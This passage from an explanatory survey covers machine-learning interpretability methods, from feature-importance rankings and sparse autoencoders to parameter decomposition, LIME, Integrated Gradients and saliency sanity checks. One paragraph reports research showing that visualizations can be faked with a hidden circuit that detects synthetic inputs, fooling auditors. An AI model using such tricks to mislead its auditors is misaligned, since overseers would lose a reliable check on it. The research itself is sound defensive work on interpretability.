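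The training method determines which of these models is chosen. Plain least squares has no unique solution here. The LASSO would rule out model B, because the absolute values of its coefficients sum to 19 instead of 1, but it would penalize x₁, x₂ and any average of the two equally. The choice matters as soon as the two features differ, perhaps because of a typing error. If x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.1, model A predicts 0.9 and model B predicts 8.1.

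Conditional permutation gives both features zero importance in both models, as it did for the floor area recorded in two units, so it cannot distinguish between the models. Shapley values differ in a similar way, depending on how missing values are filled in. For a case where both features are 1, filling them in from the whole dataset gives 0.5 and 0 for model A, and 5 and −4.5 for model B. Filling them in only from matching cases gives each feature 0.25 in both models. This gives equal credit to features that carry the same information, but hides the fact that model A never uses x₂. Shuffling the two features together, so that they stay equal, measures the importance of their shared information, which the data do determine. This importance is 0.17 for both models.

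A feature can also have a positive Shapley value when the best model doesn't use it. *MinShap* (2026) gives the example of a chain where x₁ affects x₂, x₂ affects x₃, and only x₃ affects the outcome directly. The best linear model with all three features has coefficients of 0, 0 and 1. Suppose x₁ has a variance of 1 and each later step adds independent noise with a variance of 1. Together, the features can then explain a variance of 3 in the outcome. Shapley values based on how much variance each set of features explains divide this into about 0.33 for x₁, 0.83 for x₂ and 1.83 for x₃. The first two values are positive because x₁ and x₂ would help predict the outcome if x₃ were missing. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes a related ambiguity. When features are correlated, an interaction can mean either that they achieve more together or that they duplicate each other, and Shapley values divide both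 kinds of interaction equally between the features.

### Why no ranking can satisfy everyone

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that a single ranking of features cannot always be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the first is more important in that model. It is stable if it is the same for all the models that training might produce. It is complete if it orders every pair of features, without ties.

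To prove this, suppose training can produce one model in which x₁ is more important and another in which x₂ is. A complete ranking must put one feature first, say x₁, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models. The ranking is then unfaithful to the second model, so no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. x₁ has the higher permutation importance in both models A and B, so an example of this conflict needs a third model. One such model is f(x) = x₂, which predicts the same data just as well but reverses the order.

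Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. The proof applies to importance scores from either family, including those read from the splits of a tree, so switching from sensitivity analysis to component analysis does not avoid the problem. The important question is how often training produces models with opposite rankings. If two features play exactly the same role in the data and the training method treats them alike, each should rank higher half the time. Real features are seldom so symmetrical, and a small but consistent difference can make one order much more common.

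Reversals nevertheless appear to be widespread. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and in a breast cancer dataset the order of one pair of features changed in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. Their predictions of how unequal the scores become are less reliable. For boosted trees, a simplified theory implies that the leading feature of a correlated pair gets 1 / (1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other, where ρ is their correlation. At ρ = 0.9 this ratio is 5.26, but when they counted splits in trained models, it was 1.99 for trees with a single split and 1.30 for trees three levels deep.

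They recommend giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains many models with different random seeds, averages the sizes of their Shapley values, and reports a tie if the remaining difference could be due to chance. The number of models needed is about

2.71 × σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the true average difference between two features' scores and σ is how much that difference typically varies between models. If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. If Δ is zero, no number is enough, and a tie is the correct answer.

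A tie is useful to a researcher who wants to know which features matter for models of this kind, but less useful to an applicant who was denied a loan by one particular model. Caraker and colleagues give the example of a lender whose model might rank income first after one training run and debt-to-income ratio first after another. If the deployed model relied mainly on income, an average over 25 other models would not explain its decision. The applicant needs a ranking faithful to the deployed model, along with a warning that an equally accurate model might have relied mainly on a different feature.

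## Component analysis of neural networks

In the house-price formula, each parameter multiplies something a buyer would recognise, such as floor area, but most weights in a neural network multiply the output of another part of the network. A typical neuron adds up the values from the previous layer, each multiplied by a weight, and replaces a negative total with zero. The result, called the neuron's activation, goes to the next layer. Interpreting a weight therefore requires knowing what the neurons at both ends do.

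*Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) compares two models of Portuguese students' maths grades. In a linear model whose only feature is the student's grade in Portuguese, each extra point adds 0.77 to the predicted maths grade. In a three-layer network that uses all the available features, a large first-layer weight might raise the prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the rest of the network.

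### Neurons with several meanings

Neurons can be hard to interpret too. A well-known example is unit 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes it as responding to cats, foxes and cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) lists cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, while Freiesleben and colleagues show it responding to a cat's head, a car body and a bee. The lists probably differ because each depends on which images someone looked at. Olah and colleagues rule out that the unit responds to a subtle similarity between cats and cars, because artificial images that activate it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than a shared feature.

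Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes them from faceted neurons, which respond to different things with a shared meaning. A neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons is faceted, while one that responds to dice and poetry is polysemantic. The distinction is subjective, since nobody has defined exactly what counts as a shared meaning.

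Neurons with a simple meaning appear to be rare in language models. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. Some of the others may have a simple meaning that GPT-4 missed.

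The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. This can work if few concepts occur at the same time. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, study a small network that must reconstruct five inputs after passing them through a layer of two units. Training can arrange the inputs like the corners of a regular pentagon. The first input then gives the two units the values (1, 0), the second (0.31, 0.95), the third (−0.81, 0.59), and so on. The first unit has a nonzero value for all five inputs, so it has no single meaning.

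The network reconstructs the inputs by computing how far the two values point in each of the five directions. If only the first input is present, the result is 1 for its own direction, 0.31 for the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 and replacing negative results with zero leaves only the correct input. But if the first and third inputs occur together, the result is only 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for the absent second input, so the network outputs the second input instead. This error is tolerable if such combinations are rare.

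Superposition also makes weights harder to read. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 connections that no one can examine separately.

When neurons do have a clear meaning, the weights between them can be interpreted too. InceptionV1 has neurons that detect curves at different orientations. The weights from an earlier curve detector to a later one of the same orientation are positive along the shape of the curve, so the later neuron activates when the earlier one detects pieces of curve in the right places. Olah and colleagues call a group of connected units like this a circuit. They set all the weights of such a circuit by hand, based on their account of how it works, and the result behaved much like the original.

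### Generating images that activate a unit

Feature visualization looks for the meaning of a unit by generating an input that activates it strongly. A program starts with an image of random noise and calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation. It changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this many times. The method changes inputs, as sensitivity analysis does, but it measures the activation of a component instead of the model's prediction. In simplified form, the program searches for

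x* = the image x that maximises a(x) − R(x)

where a(x) is the unit's activation and R(x) is a penalty for unnatural images.

Without a penalty or other constraint, searching for an image that activates a unit usually produces a noisy, unrecognisable pattern. One remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, although this also suppresses real edges. Another is to shift, rotate or rescale the image randomly at every step, so that only patterns that activate the unit despite these changes remain. Some researchers add a separate model of what photographs look like. This gives the most realistic images, but it can be unclear which details come from the network and which from the other model.

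A single image can also mislead. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose image seemed to show the top of a dog's head. When the program had to produce several images that differed from one another, some had no eyes, but all showed the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the unit, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture, supported the interpretation that it responded to fur-like texture.

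Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can fake its feature visualizations, and so could deceive an auditor who relies on them. They added a small circuit that detects whether the input is a photograph or an artificial image. One manipulated unit still responded to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualization showed a doughnut. With a similar circuit, they made visualizations show arbitrary pictures, such as the Mona Lisa. When they manipulated the whole last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

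Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary InceptionV1. For each class, such as cats, they compared the activations caused by the generated image with those caused by photographs. In the first two thirds of the layers, the generated cat image was about as different from photographs of cats as photographs of other classes were. The similarity increased only in the last third. So the generated image can activate the final "cat" unit through different activations in the earlier layers than photographs of cats produce.

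They also proved that the images that activate a unit most and least are not enough to predict its activation for other images, because many functions have the same highest and lowest points but differ in between. The two images allow reliable prediction only under very strong assumptions, for example that the unit is a linear function of a single input.

Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualization useful for exploring a network, but not for confirming a hypothesis about it. Their comparison with photographs covered only units in the last layer. Olah and colleagues based their case for curve detectors on generated images, photographs, drawn curves at different angles, the weights leading into the detectors and the later units that use them.

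### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts correspond to directions across many neurons, as in the pentagon, researchers can look for the directions instead of studying neurons one by one. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that they train on the activations of one layer. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the usual procedure. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns a list of activations h into a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activations from a dictionary of directions dⱼ:

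ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + a constant

Training adjusts both halves to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (|z₁| + … + |zₘ|)

The first part penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises using many directions at once.

The second input in the pentagon produces the activations (0.31, 0.95). If the dictionary contains all five directions, the autoencoder can represent these activations as 1 times the second direction, or as 1.62 times the first plus 1.62 times the third. The penalty is λ × 1 with one concept and λ × 3.24 with two, so training favours the version with one.

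Each number zⱼ then serves as a new unit, which researchers interpret by looking at the texts or images where it is large. There are usually too many units for people to do this by hand. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, trained autoencoders with 73,728 units for a layer of Gemma 2, a language model with two billion parameters. Researchers therefore typically have a language model write a description of each unit from examples, then test how well the description predicts when the unit is active.

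An autoencoder can reproduce activations well with the wrong dictionary of directions. Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When all directions were equally common, three of the types reproduced about 67% of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the directions, and one of these found only 3. The fourth type, which allows only a fixed number of active units for each input, found 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some directions were much rarer than others, all four reproduced 71% of the variation. The fixed-number type found 43% of the directions, and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

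No one knows the correct directions in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with three partly random versions. They fixed the decoder's directions at random values in the first, fixed the encoder's at random values in the second, and kept the decoder's directions close to a random starting point in the third. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, and the ordinary ones scored 0.90. In a test of how precisely someone can use the units to edit the model's behaviour, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

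In the third version, training could still change the directions, as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Such a direction can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept that was unrelated to its starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Some of this version's good scores may therefore come from learning rather than from the random starting points. But the results make it hard to argue that a high score proves that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts.

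In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. They took models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, which left the models unable to predict text. They then trained autoencoders on the randomised models' activations and had another language model describe 100 units sampled from each autoencoder. For the largest model, descriptions of units from the randomised version scored about as well as those from the trained version. Scores fell close to chance only in a control where every occurrence of a word got a new random code.

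Heap and colleagues offer a partial defence of autoencoders. Text is already sparse, since most words are absent from most sentences, and a random network may preserve this structure. An autoencoder trained on a random network could therefore describe real structure in the text, though not something the network learned. In the random models, the autoencoder's units mostly responded to one word or a few, whereas in the later layers of the trained model they responded to a wider range of words, as expected of more abstract concepts. Earlier work had also found clear differences between trained and random networks, in single-layer language models and chess-playing models. The criticism therefore applies mainly to the average interpretability score. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparison with random networks and a separate measure of how abstract the units are.

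### Replacing and removing internal parts

A unit can have a clear meaning and still make no difference to the prediction. Researchers test a unit's effect by intervening on it and recording how the output changes, which applies sensitivity analysis to components.

In activation patching, researchers run the network on two inputs and save the activations from the first run. During the second run, they replace one activation with its saved value and let the network finish. Suppose a network calculates the house-price formula with one unit for the garden and another for the product of area and garden. For a house of 100 square metres, it predicts 310 with a garden and 200 without. If the first run includes the garden and the second does not, patching the garden unit raises the second prediction from 200 to 260, and patching only the product unit raises it to 250. The garden unit thus accounts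 for 60 of the difference of 110, and the product unit for 50.

Swaps like these can also test an explanation of how a network works. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) describes a formal version of this test, in which someone proposes a simple causal model of the network and checks whether it correctly predicts the result of each swap. If it doesn't, the explanation is wrong, even if it sounds plausible.

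Ablation removes a part instead, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average. As with Shapley values, the choice of replacement value affects the result. Setting the product unit to zero lowers the price of the house with a garden from 310 to 260. Setting it to 50, the average of area times garden in the first town, lowers the price only to 285. If a unit is never zero in normal use, setting it to zero can also put the rest of the network in a state that never occurred in training, much as shuffling can create impossible houses.

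The problem of redundant causes also occurs inside networks, so removing one part at a time can miss parts that matter. Suppose two units both detect a garden, and a later unit adds their activations, up to a maximum of 1. If both have an activation of 1, removing either leaves the later unit at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0.

When some parts of a language model are removed, others can change their behaviour to compensate. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three of its attention heads, which move information between words, are mainly responsible for copying the name "Mary" to the end. Removing all three reduced the model's preference for the right name by only about 5%, because other heads that had previously done little took over.

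Removing several parts together can be misleading too. If one unit adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the output unchanged, while removing either one changes it by 5. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts parts as unimportant for an input only if removing any combination of them, fully or partially, leaves the output the same. Under this stricter condition, both of the cancelling units count as important. There are far too many combinations to test them all, so researchers have to sample them.

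### Splitting the weights into parts

Sparse autoencoders describe a network's activations but not the computations that produced them. Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that understanding a model requires understanding both. Parameter decomposition therefore splits the network's weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training stores a network's mechanisms in its weights, it is natural to look for them there.

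Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition. They write the list of all the network's weights, θ, as a sum of lists of the same length:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

One of these components might store the fact that the sky is blue, even if this involves weights in several layers. The weights can be split up in endless ways, so the components are trained to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input and each as simple as possible.

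For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then runs the network using only the sum of the components with the largest contributions as its weights. Training adjusts the components so that the output matches that of the full network, with penalties if the components don't add up to θ or are too complicated. Braun and colleagues tested the method on three small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew, including one with superposition, and recovered these mechanisms with small errors.

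The method is hard to use on larger networks. Every component takes as much memory as the whole network, and someone has to decide in advance how many components to keep. Stochastic parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced later in 2025, avoids both problems. It splits each weight matrix W into simple pieces:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ

Each piece takes the dot product of the incoming activations with a vector V, multiplies another vector U by the result, and adds this to the output. Researchers can then group pieces that work together into larger components.

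A set of small additional networks estimates how important each piece is for the current input, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies the piece by

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where g is the estimated importance and r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays intact, while a piece with an importance of 0 can end up at any strength. Training requires the output to stay the same despite these random changes, and penalises high values of g. A piece should therefore get a high importance only if the network needs it.

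In the pentagon network, the method used only five of its 20 available pieces, one for each input. Their directions matched the true ones almost perfectly, and their lengths averaged 99% of the true lengths, compared with about 90% for the older method. The two methods gave different results for another network, which calculates 100 functions with 50 neurons. The older method split the weights leaving the neurons into 100 components, roughly one for each function, while the newer one found a single mechanism made of 50 pieces that act together. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think the older result was wrong because of a poor choice of how many components to keep. If so, even the supposedly known mechanisms of a toy network can be uncertain.

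The 2026 successor, adversarial parameter decomposition, supplements random changes with a search for the combination of removals that damages the output most. The search removes only pieces the method has rated unimportant, and the method trains the decomposition to withstand these removals. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces, and on average 205 of them mattered for any one token (a word or part of a word).

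Some pieces have roles that are easy to describe. One layer has an attention head that mostly attends to the previous token. The decomposition traced this behaviour to two pieces, each spread across several of the layer's six heads. Removing the interaction between the two pieces destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Studying one head at a time would have revealed only part of this mechanism.

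Bushnaq and colleagues also compared the method with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. When they made eight times as many pieces available, the number the decomposition used barely changed, whereas transcoders used nearly every available unit, often by splitting one concept into several narrower ones. This suggests that the number of pieces used depends more on the language model than on how many the researcher makes available. The decomposition also lost less accuracy than transcoders with the same number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when all the methods were trained on the same objective.

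The decomposition still loses a good deal of the model's ability. Using only the important pieces raised the prediction loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, levels the original model had already reached after 8% to 12% of its training. The decomposition also fails under a longer search for damaging removals. On a measure where 0 means identical predictions, the difference from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, because a search could exploit tiny effects that hardly matter in practice, but they suspect that much more robustness is achievable.

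Bushnaq and colleagues also tried to edit the model by hand. One piece was active where the text was about to complete an emoticon, and they changed it so that the model would predict the letter "o", as in ":o". This worked, with some side effects. A standard method that trains a small correction to the weights had fewer side effects when trained on 947 examples. With 10 examples, it did better than the manual edit on nearby text but worse on text in general. They acknowledge that they chose a favourable case.

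A post by the method's developers, narrated by LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), calls parameter decomposition more or less ready for models that people care about. This is optimistic, since the decomposed model is tiny compared with commercial ones. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) looks only for the mechanisms that a network uses on a chosen set of data, which takes substantially less computation than decomposing the whole model.

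### Training networks with few connections

Researchers can train a network whose components are easier to separate, instead of trying to separate them after training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). During training, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

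They then looked for the circuit behind each of several simple tasks by removing as many units as possible while the model could still do the task. In one task, the model had to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One unit detected quotation marks and another distinguished single from double ones. An attention head then used the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end. The circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with a similar prediction loss.

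Sparser weights made the circuits easier to understand but the models less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also reported early attempts to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones. Seet and colleagues describe a related method, Brain-Inspired Modular Training, which penalizes connections between neurons during training. It made networks more modular with little loss of performance, but only on small tasks.

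### Several circuits for the same behaviour

A small circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour may not be the only one. In the example with two units that both detect a garden, either unit alone is enough for the later unit to reach 1. Two researchers could therefore find different working circuits, each containing only one of the two garden units.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) studied this problem in networks small enough that every candidate circuit could be examined. The networks calculated logical functions such as "exactly one of A and B is true". A network can calculate this function in several ways. For example, it can check whether at least one is true and then exclude the case where both are, or it can check for "A but not B" and "B but not A" separately. Both methods give the right answer for all four combinations of A and B, so the outputs alone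 don't show which one a network uses.

Méloux and colleagues found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have more than one valid interpretation. When they started from a proposed algorithm and looked for it in the activations, they found that different algorithms could match the same network, and that one algorithm could match it in different places.

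Méloux and colleagues themselves discuss one reply, that an explanation may not need to be unique. An engineer who wants to correct a fault could use any circuit that correctly predicts the effect of the correction. This is a weaker standard than identifying the algorithm the network uses, and a circuit that meets it for one correction may fail for another.

The other reply is to set stricter conditions. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case in which someone invents a separate component for every training example, built to give the right output for that example alone. With one more component to correct the sum, these reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly but amount to a table of memorised answers. They pass a test that removes all the unimportant parts at once, but fail one that removes them in any combination, because the components for other examples then interfere with the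 output.

Even this condition doesn't always settle which units are important. In the garden example, rating either one of the two units as important is enough, because the later unit then stays at 1 whatever happens to the other of the two.

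## Surrogate models and gradient methods, which draw on both families

Some widely used methods are hard to assign to either family. LIME changes a model's inputs but reports the coefficients of a second model. Gradient heatmaps require access to the weights but show how the prediction responds to changed pixels. To help place such methods, one can ask what the analyst changes or examines (the inputs, the training data or the internal parts) and what the analyst reports (a part of the model or a response to a change).

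Reading a regression coefficient means examining and reporting an internal part of the model, while drawing an ICE curve means changing inputs and reporting the model's response. Activation patching mixes the two approaches by changing an internal part and reporting the response.

To tell whether a number describes a model's parts or its responses to changed inputs, one can check whether it could differ between two models that always make the same predictions. If it could, it depends at least partly on the models' parts.

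### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains a single prediction by training a simple model to imitate the original model on similar inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) for use with any classifier.

The analyst first describes the case in terms a person can understand, such as which words a text contains or which patches of an image are visible. The original model may use quite different features internally. LIME then creates altered versions of the case by removing random words or greying out random patches, and runs the original model on each. Versions closer to the original case get more weight:

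π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D is the distance between the case x and the altered version z, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Finally, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

while using no more than K words or patches. In practice it picks the K features with the LASSO and then refits their weights by least squares, which removes the shrinkage that the LASSO causes.

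*Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* applies LIME to a neural network that rates the sentence "This is not bad" as positive. LIME gives both "not" and "bad" positive weights because the network's rating depends on the two words occurring together.

Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose a model gives the sentence a 0.9 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.3 without "bad", 0.1 without "not" and 0.3 without either. If all four versions count equally, the best linear imitation is

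g = 0.1 + 0.4 × not + 0.2 × bad

where each word is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Adding "bad" raises the original model's prediction by 0.6 if "not" is there and lowers it by 0.2 otherwise, and the weight of 0.2 is the average of these two changes. It is therefore a component of the surrogate and also an averaged response of the original model. This is why Molnar and colleagues could describe surrogates as a mixture of the two families.

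The average depends on the weighting. If each removed word halves a version's weight, the coefficients become 0.53 for "not" and 0.33 for "bad", because the full sentence now has more relative weight. Neither pair of coefficients is the correct one, since the analyst chooses σ.

To explain one prediction, LIME needs the model's predictions for many altered versions of the input. With 5,000 versions, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining one from a large image network took about ten minutes.

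### Fidelity

Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate's predictions match those of the original model. With equal weights, the surrogate for "This is not bad" misses each of the four predictions by 0.2, so its average squared error is 0.04. The predictions have a variance of 0.09, so the surrogate reproduces 56% of their variation. This figure gives an analyst reason to distrust the two coefficients.

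Ribeiro and colleagues recommend showing users such an estimate, and they describe two situations in which fidelity will be poor. The original model may be strongly nonlinear even close to the case, or the explanation's features may be unable to express what the model relies on. For example, if a model classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro", an explanation that selects patches of the image cannot express this. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), one of many attempts to deal with the first problem, points out that the surrogate must be simple enough to read but flexible enough to follow the original model's local behaviour.

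A global surrogate imitates the original model on all inputs instead of those near one case. In the first town, the best linear imitation of the house-price model is

price = −25 + 2.25 × area + 110 × garden

The surrogate is wrong by 10, or €10,000, for each of the four kinds of house, but it still reproduces 99% of the variation in the predictions. Someone who trusted it because of this figure would conclude that a garden adds 110 to every house, when it adds 90 to a small one and 130 to a large one. High overall fidelity can therefore hide an interaction that an owner wants to know about. Choosing a surrogate is harder for more complex models, and *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* warns that global surrogates are often either too simplistic or unreadable.

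Surrogates can also make sensitivity analysis faster. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, developed an algorithm that works only on trees. For other models, they suggest training trees on the model's predictions and analysing those trees. This adds another approximation, because the reported response is the surrogate's rather than the original model's.

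### Extracting rules, and what an imitation leaves out

A surrogate can also be a set of rules. Some methods learn the rules from a network's predictions, while others, which Molnar and colleagues mention briefly, derive them from its weights. Take a unit that becomes active when

3A + 2B + 2C > 4

where A, B and C are each 0 or 1. A together with B or C gives at least 5, while B and C without A give only 4. The unit therefore follows the rule "A and (B or C)", which anyone can work out without running the network. This is component analysis, because the rule restates an internal part. Rules learned from predictions describe a part of the surrogate.

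A surrogate with perfect fidelity may still work differently from the original. One reason is that the analyst measures fidelity on a limited set of inputs. For instance, the models x₁ and 10x₁ − 9x₂ are perfect surrogates for each other on inputs where x₁ = x₂, but they differ on all others.

If a surrogate and a network agree on every possible input, more testing can't show whether they compute the output in the same way. A network can use several methods to work out whether exactly one of A and B is true, so a surrogate with a rule for "A but not B" might always predict the output correctly even if no unit in the network follows that rule. Such a surrogate is enough for a user who wants to know how to change the outcome, but not for an engineer who wants to edit the network.

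### Gradients

The plain gradient assigns each feature the partial derivative of the prediction:

∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

An analyst without access to a model's weights could estimate the gradient of its output by changing each input feature slightly and running the model again. For an image of 10,000 pixels, this takes 10,001 predictions. With the weights, a single backward pass gives all 10,000 derivatives. The weights are used to calculate the gradient, but the gradient describes how the output responds to changed inputs, so two networks with identical predictions have the same gradients, whatever their weights.

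The gradient describes only very small changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with the function

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the prediction would be 0 instead of 1 if x were 0. LIME can fail here too, if all its altered versions fall in the flat region.

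Their alternative, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the case x and multiplies it by the distance:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

With a baseline of 0, the gradient of the example function is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the prediction, as completeness requires. Software approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points along the line usually bring the error within 5%.

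For a house of 140 square metres with a garden, compared with one of 100 square metres without, Integrated Gradients assigns 90 to the area and 120 to the garden. These are also the Shapley values, but the two methods differ for f = min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and a case of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole change to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the case, while Shapley values split the change equally between the features. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. They argued that their method was the only one of its type with certain desirable properties, but other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) proves uniqueness under revised conditions.

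The line can also pass through impossible inputs. Halfway between the two houses is one of 120 square metres with half a garden.

An unexpected attribution can help researchers find a fault inside a model. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given target, such as a protein. Several atoms in the same molecule received identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. This happened because the network's architecture was flawed and didn't fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms.

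### Passing a score back through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, produces similar heatmaps in a different way. It starts with the output score and divides it among the units of the previous layer in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input. In the simplest version, unit i receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ] × Rⱼ

where aᵢ is its activation, wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit j in the next layer, and Rⱼ is the score that unit j has to pass on. The total stays the same from layer to layer.

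The result depends on how the network arranges its calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two small networks that always give the same output. For inputs that are never negative, they amount to

f = max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1)

g = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − x₂)

With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both networks output 1. In f, the last unit receives 3 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, so the formula divides the score of 1 into 1.5 and −0.5. In g, an earlier unit subtracts the constant, so the last unit receives 2 and −1, and the scores are 2 and −1. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

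LRP therefore examines internal parts, and its scores describe how those parts make up the output, so it is closer to component analysis even though it ends in a heatmap of the input. Sundararajan and colleagues treat its dependence on the arrangement as a defect. It is a defect if the heatmap is supposed to describe the network's behaviour, but a description of the calculation should change when the calculation does. The contrast can also disappear. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that a common version of LRP equals the gradient multiplied by the input in networks made of such units without added constants.

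### The randomization checks of 2018

A saliency map can look convincing without reflecting what a network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces images much like some saliency maps. They proposed two tests. The first replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the maps before and after. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised them, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If the maps hardly change, they can't reveal much about what the network has learned.

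Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero during the backward pass, failed because its heatmaps stayed nearly the same even when every weight was random. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after much of the network had been randomized, but the signs of the scores changed almost at once, so a comparison that included the signs showed no remaining similarity.

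Later work weakened these conclusions. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the test images mostly showed a single centred object. Even a random network may respond mainly to that object, so a correct heatmap could look the same for random and trained networks. They designed tasks that avoided this problem. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for a trained one, so it passed, as did plain gradients.

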